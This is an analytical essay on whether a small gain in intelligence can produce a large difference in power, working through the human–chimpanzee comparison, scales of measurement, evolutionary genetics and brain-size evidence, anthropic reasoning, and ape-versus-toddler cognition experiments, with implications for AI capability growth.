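# Whether a small gain in intelligence can produce a large difference in worldly impact

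## What does the claim say, and on what scale is a gain in intelligence small?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived a few million years ago, a short time in the history of life. Chimpanzees still live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa, while humans number more than eight billion, live on every continent and have walked on the Moon. Several writers on artificial intelligence take this contrast as evidence that a small gain in intelligence can bring a very large gain in power, and ask what a modest gain in machine ability might do. Critics reply that human power comes mostly from knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, and much less from the individual brain.

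Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. Worldly impact means how much an individual, a species or a system changes the world through population, energy use, technology, output or control over others. Both sides could accept these definitions, but they would still disagree about which gains count as "small", because intelligence has no standard unit.

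### The argument in five steps

1. Little evolutionary time separates humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. Fossils and genes test this, and they also show when in that time the important changes came. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that the great leap did not follow soon after the split.
2. So the change in cognition was small. Here the question is whether a short time implies a small change at all.
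3. The difference in worldly impact is vast. Nobody disputes its size, but it is unclear how much of it an individual human brain can claim and how much belongs to accumulated culture. Experiments that set single humans against single apes help to divide the credit.
4. So a small gain in intelligence can have vast effects. Models of how skills pass from one individual to another bear on this, as do differences in ability among living people. It also matters whether the human leap was a one-time gain, meaning a benefit from crossing a threshold that nobody can obtain again by crossing it a second time.
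5. So modest gains in AI ability could have vast effects too. That depends on how far the human case carries over to machines, and on what measured gains in AI models have so far done for the tasks they complete, for research and for the economy.

Step 4 follows only if the small change in step 2 caused the vast difference in step 3. Human ancestors' hands, vocal tracts, length of childhood and group size also changed. If those changes caused much of the difference, the argument attributes too much of it to intelligence. Step 4 is also limited to the claim that a small gain *can* have vast effects. One case in the history of life is fairly good evidence that this can happen, but almost no evidence that it usually does.

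### Where the argument comes from

The best-known early form of the argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (draft, Yudkowsky 2006; published, Yudkowsky 2008). He complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein when it should make them think of humans as a species. Psychologists measure differences between people with the g factor, a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Yudkowsky compared these differences to millimetres of height among giants. On the range from amoeba to human, he wrote, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. The chapter later claims that selection on the brains of hominins (members of the human line after its split from the chimpanzee line) was steady, but their effect on the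 world jumped once their intelligence passed some threshold.

The diagram that usually accompanies the argument comes from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*. It puts mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a long line, with a great deal of empty space to the right, whereas everyday life suggests a line that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky measured distance by differences in brain design. He put the village idiot close to Einstein because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they differ at most by some minor genetic tuning. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. The essay attributes the disagreement to a gap in imagination between people who grew up on science fiction and people who did not. Hofstadter's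 objection has more merit than that, because a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts cannot by itself place the chimpanzee far from Einstein and the village idiot close to him.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument and a version of the line to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation led to a great leap in what our ancestors could do.

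In between came a long technical report. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what return a mind gets when it invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. His evolutionary evidence there is that successive improvements to hominin brains did not take ten times longer each time, though he calls the quick version of this "incredibly oversimplified". That is a claim about how much intelligence a given amount of natural selection buys. The five-step argument needs a claim about how much impact a given amount of intelligence buys. Yudkowsky makes a similar separation himself when he discusses brain size: a bigger brain may or may not yield better thinking, and better thinking may or may not yield more offspring. (John von Neumann, by reputation among the cleverest people who ever lived, had one child.)

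The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows only how much time evolution had and how much worldly impact resulted. Nobody observes the gain in intelligence that produced this impact, so any claim about the size of that gain depends on how one measures it.

### Ranks, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales of measurement by what one can sensibly do with the numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, adds a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Most measures of worldly impact, such as energy use and head counts, are ratio scales, so step 3 is well founded. Step 2 would need at least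 an interval scale of intelligence that covers both species. Here, "absolute scale" means such a scale, one on which equal steps mean equal amounts of ability.

IQ ranks people against a sample, so it does not provide a scale for measuring the size of a gain in intelligence. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the raw scores, and adjust them to fit a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 per cent of the sample. The even spacing of the points comes from the bell curve that the test makers chose. IQ also does not register a change in everyone at once, because the average is 100 by definition. Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that scores have risen slowly over the past century once this adjustment is removed. Chimpanzees have no place on the scale because none were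 in the sample, so a remark such as "chimpanzees have an IQ of 30" does not measure the distance between the species.

The example below shows how much the choice of scale matters. Suppose a test gives the four figures on Yudkowsky's line the invented scores in the second column. The fourth column gives the base-10 logarithms of those scores.

| | Score | Gap from the row above | Logarithm of the score | Gap from the row above |
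|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Chimpanzee | 100 | 99 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Village idiot | 1,000 | 900 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Einstein | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Both columns put the four in the same order, and each can be calculated from the other. The step from chimpanzee to village idiot is nine times as large as the step from mouse to chimpanzee on the raw scores, but half as large on the logarithms. Einstein is far to the right on the raw scores, as Hofstadter wanted, and close to the village idiot on the logarithms, as Yudkowsky drew him. If the test gives only an order, the two men have no factual disagreement about where to put Einstein.

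A change of scale can also create or remove an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves at a runaway pace. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line when measured in logarithms. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows how a change of scale can create an explosion. He imagines a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play counts as intelligence 1 and a program's intelligence *I* climbs steadily towards it. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − *I*), it goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. A rise in *I* from 0.001 to 0.002 barely changes the new number, but an equal rise from 0.998 to 0.999 takes it from 500 to 1,000. The program plays exactly the same chess on either scale. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because an extra 0.001 seems like only a little more intelligence wherever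 it falls, but he does not claim to prove it.

### What test models and chess ratings can fix

Psychologists and chess federations do have methods that improve on a bare ranking. Item response theory, which many large examination bodies use, places people and questions on the same line. Each person has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the distance between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

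1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88 per cent when it is two units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) by about 2.7 on every question in the test. The statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of each person's answers.

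Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, with an opponent in place of the question. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten game points for every one the opponent scores, with a draw worth half a point to each. After each game, the federation slightly raises the rating of a player who did better than the ratings predicted and slightly lowers that of one who did worse. Yudkowsky notes that a given Elo gap should imply the same chance of winning anywhere on the scale.

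This is real progress, because a wrong set of distances would now predict wrong results. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary (nothing in chess requires the number 400). A more serious problem is that we can replace ratings of 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 with "strengths" of 1, 10 and 100, and say that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. Every prediction stays the same, but the two equal steps of 400 become steps of 9 and 90. People prefer ratings because adding is easier than multiplying, but no set of game results could show which scale gives the true amounts of chess ability.

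Comparing species is also difficult because the method needs overlap in their results. If every human solves every problem in a set and every chimpanzee fails every one, the best-fitting distance between them is infinite, and researchers can't tell from the data whether the gap is narrow or wide. They would need problems on which both species sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and they would have to assume that success on all of them depends on one kind of ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects that assumption for AI because a system may do brilliantly on one type of task and fail at another that looks obvious, so it can't be accurately described by a single line from less to more intelligent.

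### Choosing an independent yardstick

It is sensible to name the specific quantity being measured instead of using the word "intelligence". Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) lists several possible measures, including the evolutionary work behind a difference, the number of neurons, brain structure and performance on tasks. It asserts that on any of them the gap from mouse to chimpanzee is immense and the gap from an average person to Einstein is trivial, and it warns against expecting AI to take ten years to cross each gap. I think this is right for neurons but too confident for performance, where the size of the gap depends on the task. In chess, for example, human ability varies widely.

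Each candidate scale also has its own weakness. The time evolution took depends on how strong selection was. Brain tissue is easy to measure, and Yudkowsky says humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex. But he thinks most of the difference between the species lies in how the brain works rather than its size, and von Neumann did not need a brain twice the normal size. Counting genetic differences is worse, because a tiny change by that count can have a large effect. Yudkowsky mentions, for another purpose, that a mutation in a single gene controlling the body plan can produce a fruit fly embryo that develops normally except that it has no head.

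Computing power is an unreliable measure of machine intelligence because better programs can do more with the same amount. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran, by Yudkowsky's figures, at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second. With about a fifth of the computing power, it had a lead of about 500 rating points, enough to take about 95 per cent of the points in a match.

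Time, tissue, genes and computing power measure what went into a mind, or what it is made of, and a small difference in these may correspond to a large difference in what the mind can do. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that all human brains share nearly the same design, but rejects the popular inference that AI must therefore pass through the human range very quickly. Two engines built to the same blueprint can differ enormously in power if one has a cracked cylinder, and an engineer who has just matched the cracked engine may still need years to match the sound one.

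The claim that a small gain has vast effects therefore makes sense only if we specify the scale on which the gain is small. For step 5, the useful scales measure the resources AI developers use, such as computing power, money and research time. Evolution used different resources, and Yudkowsky himself expects the difficulty of a given improvement to follow different curves for evolution, human engineers and an AI.

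### Two readings of the claim

Even with an agreed scale for intelligence, "a small gain can have vast effects" can mean either that a slightly more intelligent individual is immediately far more powerful through its own abilities, or that a slight gain starts a process that eventually leads to great power.

If the claim is about individuals, a lone human without tools or teachers should far outperform a lone chimpanzee at many things that matter. Competition is one way a slight edge could have such a large effect. Hutter describes a society of near-perfect minds in which a tiny advantage decides who survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a winner-take-all race, though he admits that the sporting analogy is weak. In such a contest, the size of the gap between minds hardly matters, so an ordinal scale is enough.

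On the process reading, the lone human can be unimpressive. Yudkowsky uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, to illustrate how a small change can transform a process, though he warns that he is not arguing by analogy. The key number in the reactor was *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. When *k* is below 1, each neutron fed in from outside leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is ten if *k* is 0.9, a hundred if it is 0.99, and a thousand if it is 0.999. When *k* is above 1, the number grows until something intervenes. Enrico Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown by a factor of about 16,000. The rise in *k* from 0.9 to 0.99 was far larger than the last rise from 0.999 to 1.0006,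 but it would have increased the total only tenfold.

For early humans, the obvious candidate for such a process is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that improve over generations until no one person could have invented them alone. For AI, it is machines that do AI research. The two readings call for different evidence and have different implications for AI. If impact rises steeply with individual intelligence, a system somewhat above the human level should be formidable by itself. If the human leap came from starting a process, a further small gain matters greatly only where it can start another one, and humans may already have gained the main benefit of cumulative culture.

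On the process reading, past trends give little warning of a threshold. In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, a sceptic looks at the first talking hominins and points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without transforming anything. The sceptic is reasonable but turns out to be wrong. However, anyone who predicts a threshold can cite this example, so it cannot show that one lies just ahead. Showing that requires knowing something about the process itself, as Fermi did when he calculated beforehand that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium.

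## Does the short time since the split from chimpanzees show that the cognitive change was small?

The second step of the argument infers that the cognitive change was small because the time was short. That inference also depends on how fast natural selection can change a mind, since fast evolution could produce a large change in a short time. We know roughly from fossils and genomes how long hominin evolution took, but the speed is harder to establish, and most of the disagreement is about that.

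### The date of the split

Geneticists date the split by counting mutations. Both lines collect mutations after they part, so the time since two copies of a stretch of DNA had a common source is roughly

*d* / (2*μ*),

where *d* is the share of DNA positions that differ and *μ* is the number of mutations per position per year. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 1.2 per cent of the positions that natural selection probably leaves alone. Comparisons of children's DNA with their parents' imply about half a mutation per billion positions per year, which gives 12 million years. *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock* does not rule that date out, but notes that the same method puts the split between humans and orangutans at an implausible 31 million years ago.

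Such dates come out too old partly because the ancestral population already contained different versions of its genes, just as people differ today. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference* estimates that about a quarter of the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA are older than the split between the species. The dates also depend on the assumed length of a generation. According to *Generation Length*, the widely accepted dates of 4 to 6 million years relied on generation lengths with no apparent basis in evidence. Langergraber and colleagues used genetic tests of parentage to find the real ages of chimpanzee parents, which averaged 24.6 years, and dated the split to 7 to 8 million years ago. Using the newest genomes, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split somewhat later, at 5.5 to 6.3 million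 years ago.

At 25 years per generation, the range from 5.5 to 8 million years amounts to 220,000 to 320,000 generations. I will use 6 million years and 240,000 generations below. Nervous systems are more than half a billion years old, so evolution spent about 1 per cent of their history on the human line after the split. (It spent the same time on the chimpanzee line, and the common ancestor was not a chimpanzee.)

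### Brains, neurons and genes

According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of about 350 cubic centimetres, and the average for *Homo sapiens* reached 1,499 late in the Old Stone Age before falling somewhat. *Australopithecus*, a group of upright walkers that lived between the two, had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, no larger than a great ape's. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives the same range, 1,350 to 1,500, for our species and for Neanderthals, who died out about 40,000 years ago. It also describes an exception, *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores that made sophisticated tools less than 100,000 years ago with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres.

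Most of the growth in brain size came long after the split. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 233 fossils from fourteen earlier studies and found that brain size hardly changed between 3.2 and 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, paused until about 700,000 years ago and then grew again until the end of the last ice age. The two periods of growth add up to about 1.2 million years, or 48,000 generations. Vinding's objection that the great leap did not follow soon after the split is therefore correct for brain size, but the time since the split also overstates how long the brain took to grow.

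Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, asked whether brains grew within each species or mainly when a new species appeared. They collected 285 skull capacities, along with dates and estimates of body mass. Because it is uncertain how the hominin species are related and where some fossils belong, they ran each model 1,000 times with different family trees and different plausible values for the fossils. Brains grew within species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. Once the models accounted for body mass and this growth within species, how recently a species lived did not predict its brain size, and neither did the number of times its lineage had split.

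*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* takes the opposite view. It finds long periods without change in many regions, and argues that steady pressure within species would have produced a smoother record. Gingerich's results explain some of this conflict, because the same fossils appear static when he compares them over short intervals but appear to show a steady increase when he fits one line through all of them. On any of these accounts, the growth took tens of thousands of generations, so no single mutation produced the human brain's size.

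Neuron count is a better measure than brain volume. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates it by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. Humans have about 86 billion neurons by this method, and chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion. She calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain, because any primate with a brain our size should have about that many neurons. A rodent with a brain that large would have far fewer, because rodent neurons get bigger and sparser as the brain grows. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so a chimpanzee has about 400 times as many as a mouse, while a human has about three times as many as a chimpanzee. The human gain is therefore small as a ratio. However, an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, so the total doesn't measure intelligence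 either.

The size of the genetic difference also depends on how it is counted. The familiar 1.2 per cent covers only DNA that lines up neatly between the two species. Earlier comparisons left out the most repetitive regions, which Yoo and colleagues have now sequenced in six species of ape. They found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one, partly for technical reasons. Most of these differences probably have nothing to do with the brain, so we can't infer much about cognition from either percentage.

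A few genes are more informative. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* lists at least five families of duplicated genes that researchers have linked to the growth of the human frontal cortex. One of them, ARHGAP11B, arose about 5 million years ago when part of an older gene was copied, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes*. Another family, NOTCH2NL, acts on the progenitor cells that produce neurons in the fetus. Egyes and Gokhman (2026), in *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, explain that these genes delay the progenitors' maturation, so the cells go on renewing themselves for longer. If every progenitor divided into two progenitors once more before making neurons, the final number of neurons would double. In this idealised case, two extra rounds would be more than enough for the threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans.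 (The human neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, by the figure in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*.)

So a very small genetic change could produce a much larger brain, but it isn't clear that this is what happened. NOTCH2NL genes most likely also multiplied independently in chimpanzees and gorillas, whose brains stayed much smaller. Egyes and Gokhman say that biologists still have a poor understanding of which genetic changes expanded the cortex and why selection favoured them.

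### Why did such an expensive organ keep growing?

The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky argues from this figure that extra thinking kept bringing benefits as hominins evolved. Natural selection should divide the body's energy so that a little more would produce the same gain in offspring whether it went to the brain or to the immune system. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with only 19 per cent of the body's energy, and further thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting leads people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

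If Yudkowsky is right, neither the cognitive benefit of extra brain tissue nor the reproductive benefit of better thinking fell sharply while brains were growing. He also argues from the evolutionary record against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times.

I think the lighting argument is weaker than it looks, because brains could also have grown when energy became more plentiful. If meat and cooking gave hominins more energy to spend, an extra unit of it was worth less everywhere in the body. The brain would then have grown even if its design had not improved and the returns on thinking were falling. Selection may also not have been acting on brain size at all. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024)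 presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brains grow because they share a genetic basis with ovarian follicles that mature late in development. The model shows that growing brains are not by themselves proof of selection for intelligence, though its good fit does not prove that evolution worked this way.

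Yudkowsky admits that brain size gives very little quantitative information. Childbirth may have stopped heads from getting larger, though some people with unusually large heads were born safely. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so he infers that recent evolution has not strongly favoured size as such. He also points out that a brain 25 per cent larger than average does not automatically make its owner superintelligent, since some people already have brains that large. By Gingerich's figures for modern brains, about one person in 160 does.

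He does suggest a reason why growth might have sped up. An innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything by 1 per cent is a bad purchase for a $10 million company but a good one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a better way of processing information is more useful in a larger brain, and a larger brain is more useful when it processes information better. This would fit the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found, and the finding in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* that relative brain size evolved faster over time. But sociality, tools and language could have created the same kind of feedback, so we can't tell from the acceleration which was responsible.

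### How many changes fit into six million years?

Years are a poor measure of how much selection took place. Yudkowsky notes that a contest between two humans is much more likely to depend on who has the better brain than a contest between two scorpions, where armour matters more. As hominins did more with their brains, selection probably concentrated on them. He considers the possibility that selection on brains was a thousand times stronger in the last 1.8 million years than before. In that case, a brief period could contain as much selection for intelligence as all earlier brain evolution. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a related argument, that evolution was hardly selecting for humanlike abilities until recently.)

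A complicated new mechanism has to evolve in sequence when the changes it requires depend on one another, which limits how fast even strong selection can produce it. Suppose that mutation B helps only individuals who already have mutation A, and C helps only those who have both. B cannot spread until A is common, and C cannot spread until both are.

Population genetics gives a rough speed for this process. Say that carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + *s* offspring for every one that others have. The mutation then has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. If it does spread, it takes about

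2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations, where *N* is the size of the population. Yudkowsky's example is an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, which takes 875 generations.

Early human populations were probably smaller. With *N* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.01, the natural logarithm of *N* is 9.21, so the mutation needs 2 × 9.21 / 0.01, or about 1,840 generations. That is 46,000 years, and 6 million years has room for some 130 such steps one after another. The answer depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

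| Advantage *s* | Chance that the mutation spreads | Generations to spread | Years | Steps in sequence in 6 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,400 | 460,000 | 13 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,840 | 46,000 | 130 |
| 3% | 6% | 610 | 15,000 | 390 |

These figures leave out the wait for the next useful mutation to appear. At the mutation rate from the dating calculation, a mutation at a particular position in the DNA appears about once in 4,000 generations in a population of 10,000. When *s* is 1 per cent, only one in fifty of these mutations spreads, so a step that needed that exact mutation would take about 200,000 generations, which is most of the time since the split. The total gets close to 130 only if hundreds of different mutations would work at each stage. But the steps can overlap, because B can start to spread once A is common, before everyone has it.

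I would not call 130 successive improvements to one mechanism a small change, but they are too few to build a complicated new organ from nothing. This fits the anatomy, since human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many minor adjustments. The short time is therefore good evidence that evolution did not redesign the brain from scratch, but much weaker evidence about how much it could improve existing features.

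### What breeders can do in a few generations

The limit on sequences does not apply to changes that help independently, since many of these can spread at the same time. Traits such as height and brain size depend on a great many genes with small effects, and a population already contains much of the variation that selection needs. Biologists predict how such a trait will respond with the breeder's equation,

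*R* = *h*²*S*.

Here *S* is the difference between the parents' average and the average of their whole generation. The heritability *h*² is the share of the variation that comes from genes whose effects add up and pass to offspring. *R* is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. If the parents are on average 2 centimetres taller than their generation and heritability is one half, their children will be on average about 1 centimetre taller than that generation.

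By Gingerich's estimate, brain volume rose by about 13.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, where one standard deviation is about 10 per cent of brain size. Suppose that in each generation the 1 per cent of individuals with the smallest brains had left no children, and that heritability was one half. The average parent's brain would then have been about 0.027 standard deviations larger than the population average (*S*), and average brain size would have risen by about 0.013 standard deviations per generation (*R*). At that rate, the whole increase would take about 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years. If only the smallest-brained individual in every 20,000 had left no children, brain volume would still have risen at the average rate in the fossil record.

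This simple calculation assumes a steady supply of genetic variation and no other pressure on brain size. Even so, more than a hundred times as many generations were available as the growth required. If selection for larger brains was at all strong, something must have opposed it most of the time. Plausible candidates are the extra energy that larger brains use and difficult births.

Gingerich infers even faster change over single generations, about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which is typical of field studies of living animals. At that rate the full increase would have taken about 90 generations if every step had gone the same way, but the steps mostly cancel out. I would not put much weight on the 0.15 figure, because his estimate falls to 0.009 when he groups the fossils into periods of 100,000 years to reduce the noise.

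Experiments with artificial selection are better evidence that large changes can happen quickly. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil content of its kernels, which rose from around 5 per cent to around 20 per cent in about a hundred generations. Brain size also responds to selection. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that they had bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size, and that relative brain size differed by 9 per cent between the two groups after two generations. Large-brained females did better on a test of telling different numbers of symbols apart. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer young, which helps explain why wild guppies had not already evolved larger brains.

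These breeders produced only changes of degree, such as guppies that count better, and nothing close to language. But 240,000 generations is a very long time for such changes to accumulate, and a large enough change of degree in memory or planning might count as a large cognitive change.

### Strong selection would imply a large gap

Yudkowsky reaches much the same conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the second step of the argument. If selection on hominin brains was unusually strong, he writes, we should suspect "huge cognitive gaps between humans and chimpanzees". A great deal of selection would have brought a normal return in cognitive ability. His reason is that, under the fixation formulas, a mutation that brings almost no benefit will almost certainly disappear, and will spread very slowly if it survives. So a small cognitive gap can't easily be combined with a large amount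 of selection and sharply falling returns on each mutation, because very little evolution would happen under those conditions.

He allows one important exception, runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer. A tiny cognitive advantage can then lead to many more offspring, so selection could be strong even if ability changed little. I think the exception is broader than he suggests, because competition for status or food could have the same effect whenever the winner takes most of the reward.

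Yudkowsky also needs to show that improvements did not become steadily harder to find. In his example, the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. He anticipates the objection that these are just three named fossils, and that nobody knows how much cognition improved in either interval. He answers that tools, campfires and brain sizes seem to advance at a constant or rising rate. The plateaus Gingerich reports make this less convincing for brain size.

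His other answer is that if progress became much harder at each stage, the species behind should have had time to catch up. Several species would then be nearly as clever as humans, just as many species are poisonous and no single one dominates. But humans did have close competitors, the Neanderthals, until about 40,000 years ago. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, hold humans responsible for the extinction of all other hominins and suggest that the first species to dominate through tools may prevent others from evolving similar intelligence. The absence of rivals today is therefore weak evidence about how difficult the last improvements were. It also makes the gap look more sudden than it was, because our nearest living relative split from our line 6 million years ago.

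### Could the human line just have been lucky?

I have not yet accounted for the fact that creatures can only wonder how intelligence evolved on planets where it did, so human evolution may not be a fair example of what natural selection does. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, brains improve along a smooth path and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Every intelligent species would find in either case that intelligence had evolved on its planet, so our existence does not show that intelligence was easy to evolve. Our ancestors might therefore have gone through a large and extremely improbable change in a short time.

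Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You would be certain to see a low number after heads but would have only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for a world with more people. That favours tails by a hundred to one, which exactly cancels the evidence from your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

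The Self-Indication Assumption gives overwhelming support to the view that intelligence evolves easily, since that would produce far more observers like us. Even if the other evidence were a trillion trillion to one against this view, people who accept the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. I find it hard to accept that much confidence from so little observation, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that others may object too. The Self-Sampling Assumption doesn't provide this support, so people who use it have to look at the details of evolutionary history.

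Complex learning, memory and tool use evolved separately in octopuses, crows and elephants. This is evidence against the idea that it takes extraordinary luck for animals with simple nervous systems to evolve into clever ones. It is weaker evidence about the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence, because no other living lineage has reached that level.

Yudkowsky imagines a large number of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, where each lock takes ten or a hundred hours on average. Nearly all of them fail. Among the few who succeed, a hundred-hour lock takes about as long as a ten-hour lock, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. Similarly, if intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, then on the few planets where intelligence evolves, those steps should be spread fairly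 evenly over the planet's history.

Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce humans, and the time since the split from chimpanzees is only 0.15 per cent of that. Two hard steps would rarely occur so close together by chance, so Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has happened since the split. Yudkowsky goes further and thinks the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for even one to be plausible. A rough calculation supports him. If there were seven hard steps in 5.5 billion years of habitability, the chance that a particular one followed the previous one within 6 million years would be less than 1 per cent. Extraordinary luck on the human line is therefore unlikely, but natural selection may still have produced a large cognitive change without it.

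## What can an individual human do that an individual ape cannot?

Fossils and genomes are not enough to determine how large the cognitive change was, so psychologists have compared humans and apes more directly by giving them the same problems. They usually test small children, because adults have spent decades learning from other people. In this section, intelligence means the share of trials an individual gets right on a particular task. A single overall score would be misleading because the results differ so much between tasks.

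### Toddlers and apes on the same sixteen tasks

The best-known comparison is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), which tested 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each individual spent three to five hours on sixteen tasks. Ten tasks involved the physical world, such as tracking hidden food, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

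The battery could separate two explanations of human success. If humans simply have more general intelligence (better memory, faster learning, sounder inference), children should be ahead by a similar margin on everything. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from others, children too young for school should roughly match apes on physical problems and beat them on social ones. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

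| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tracking a reward as containers swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to the cup that hides a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
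| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |

The averages fit the second explanation well, but the results on individual tasks fit it less well. Chimpanzees were much better at using the stick, while children were better on all three tasks where they had to work out a hidden cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be especially good at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

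The social gap also depends heavily on a few trials. The overall social score is the average of three scales. One of these, social learning, has only three trials per individual but accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between children and chimpanzees. Children lead by an average of 38 points across all three scales, but by 20 when social learning is excluded.

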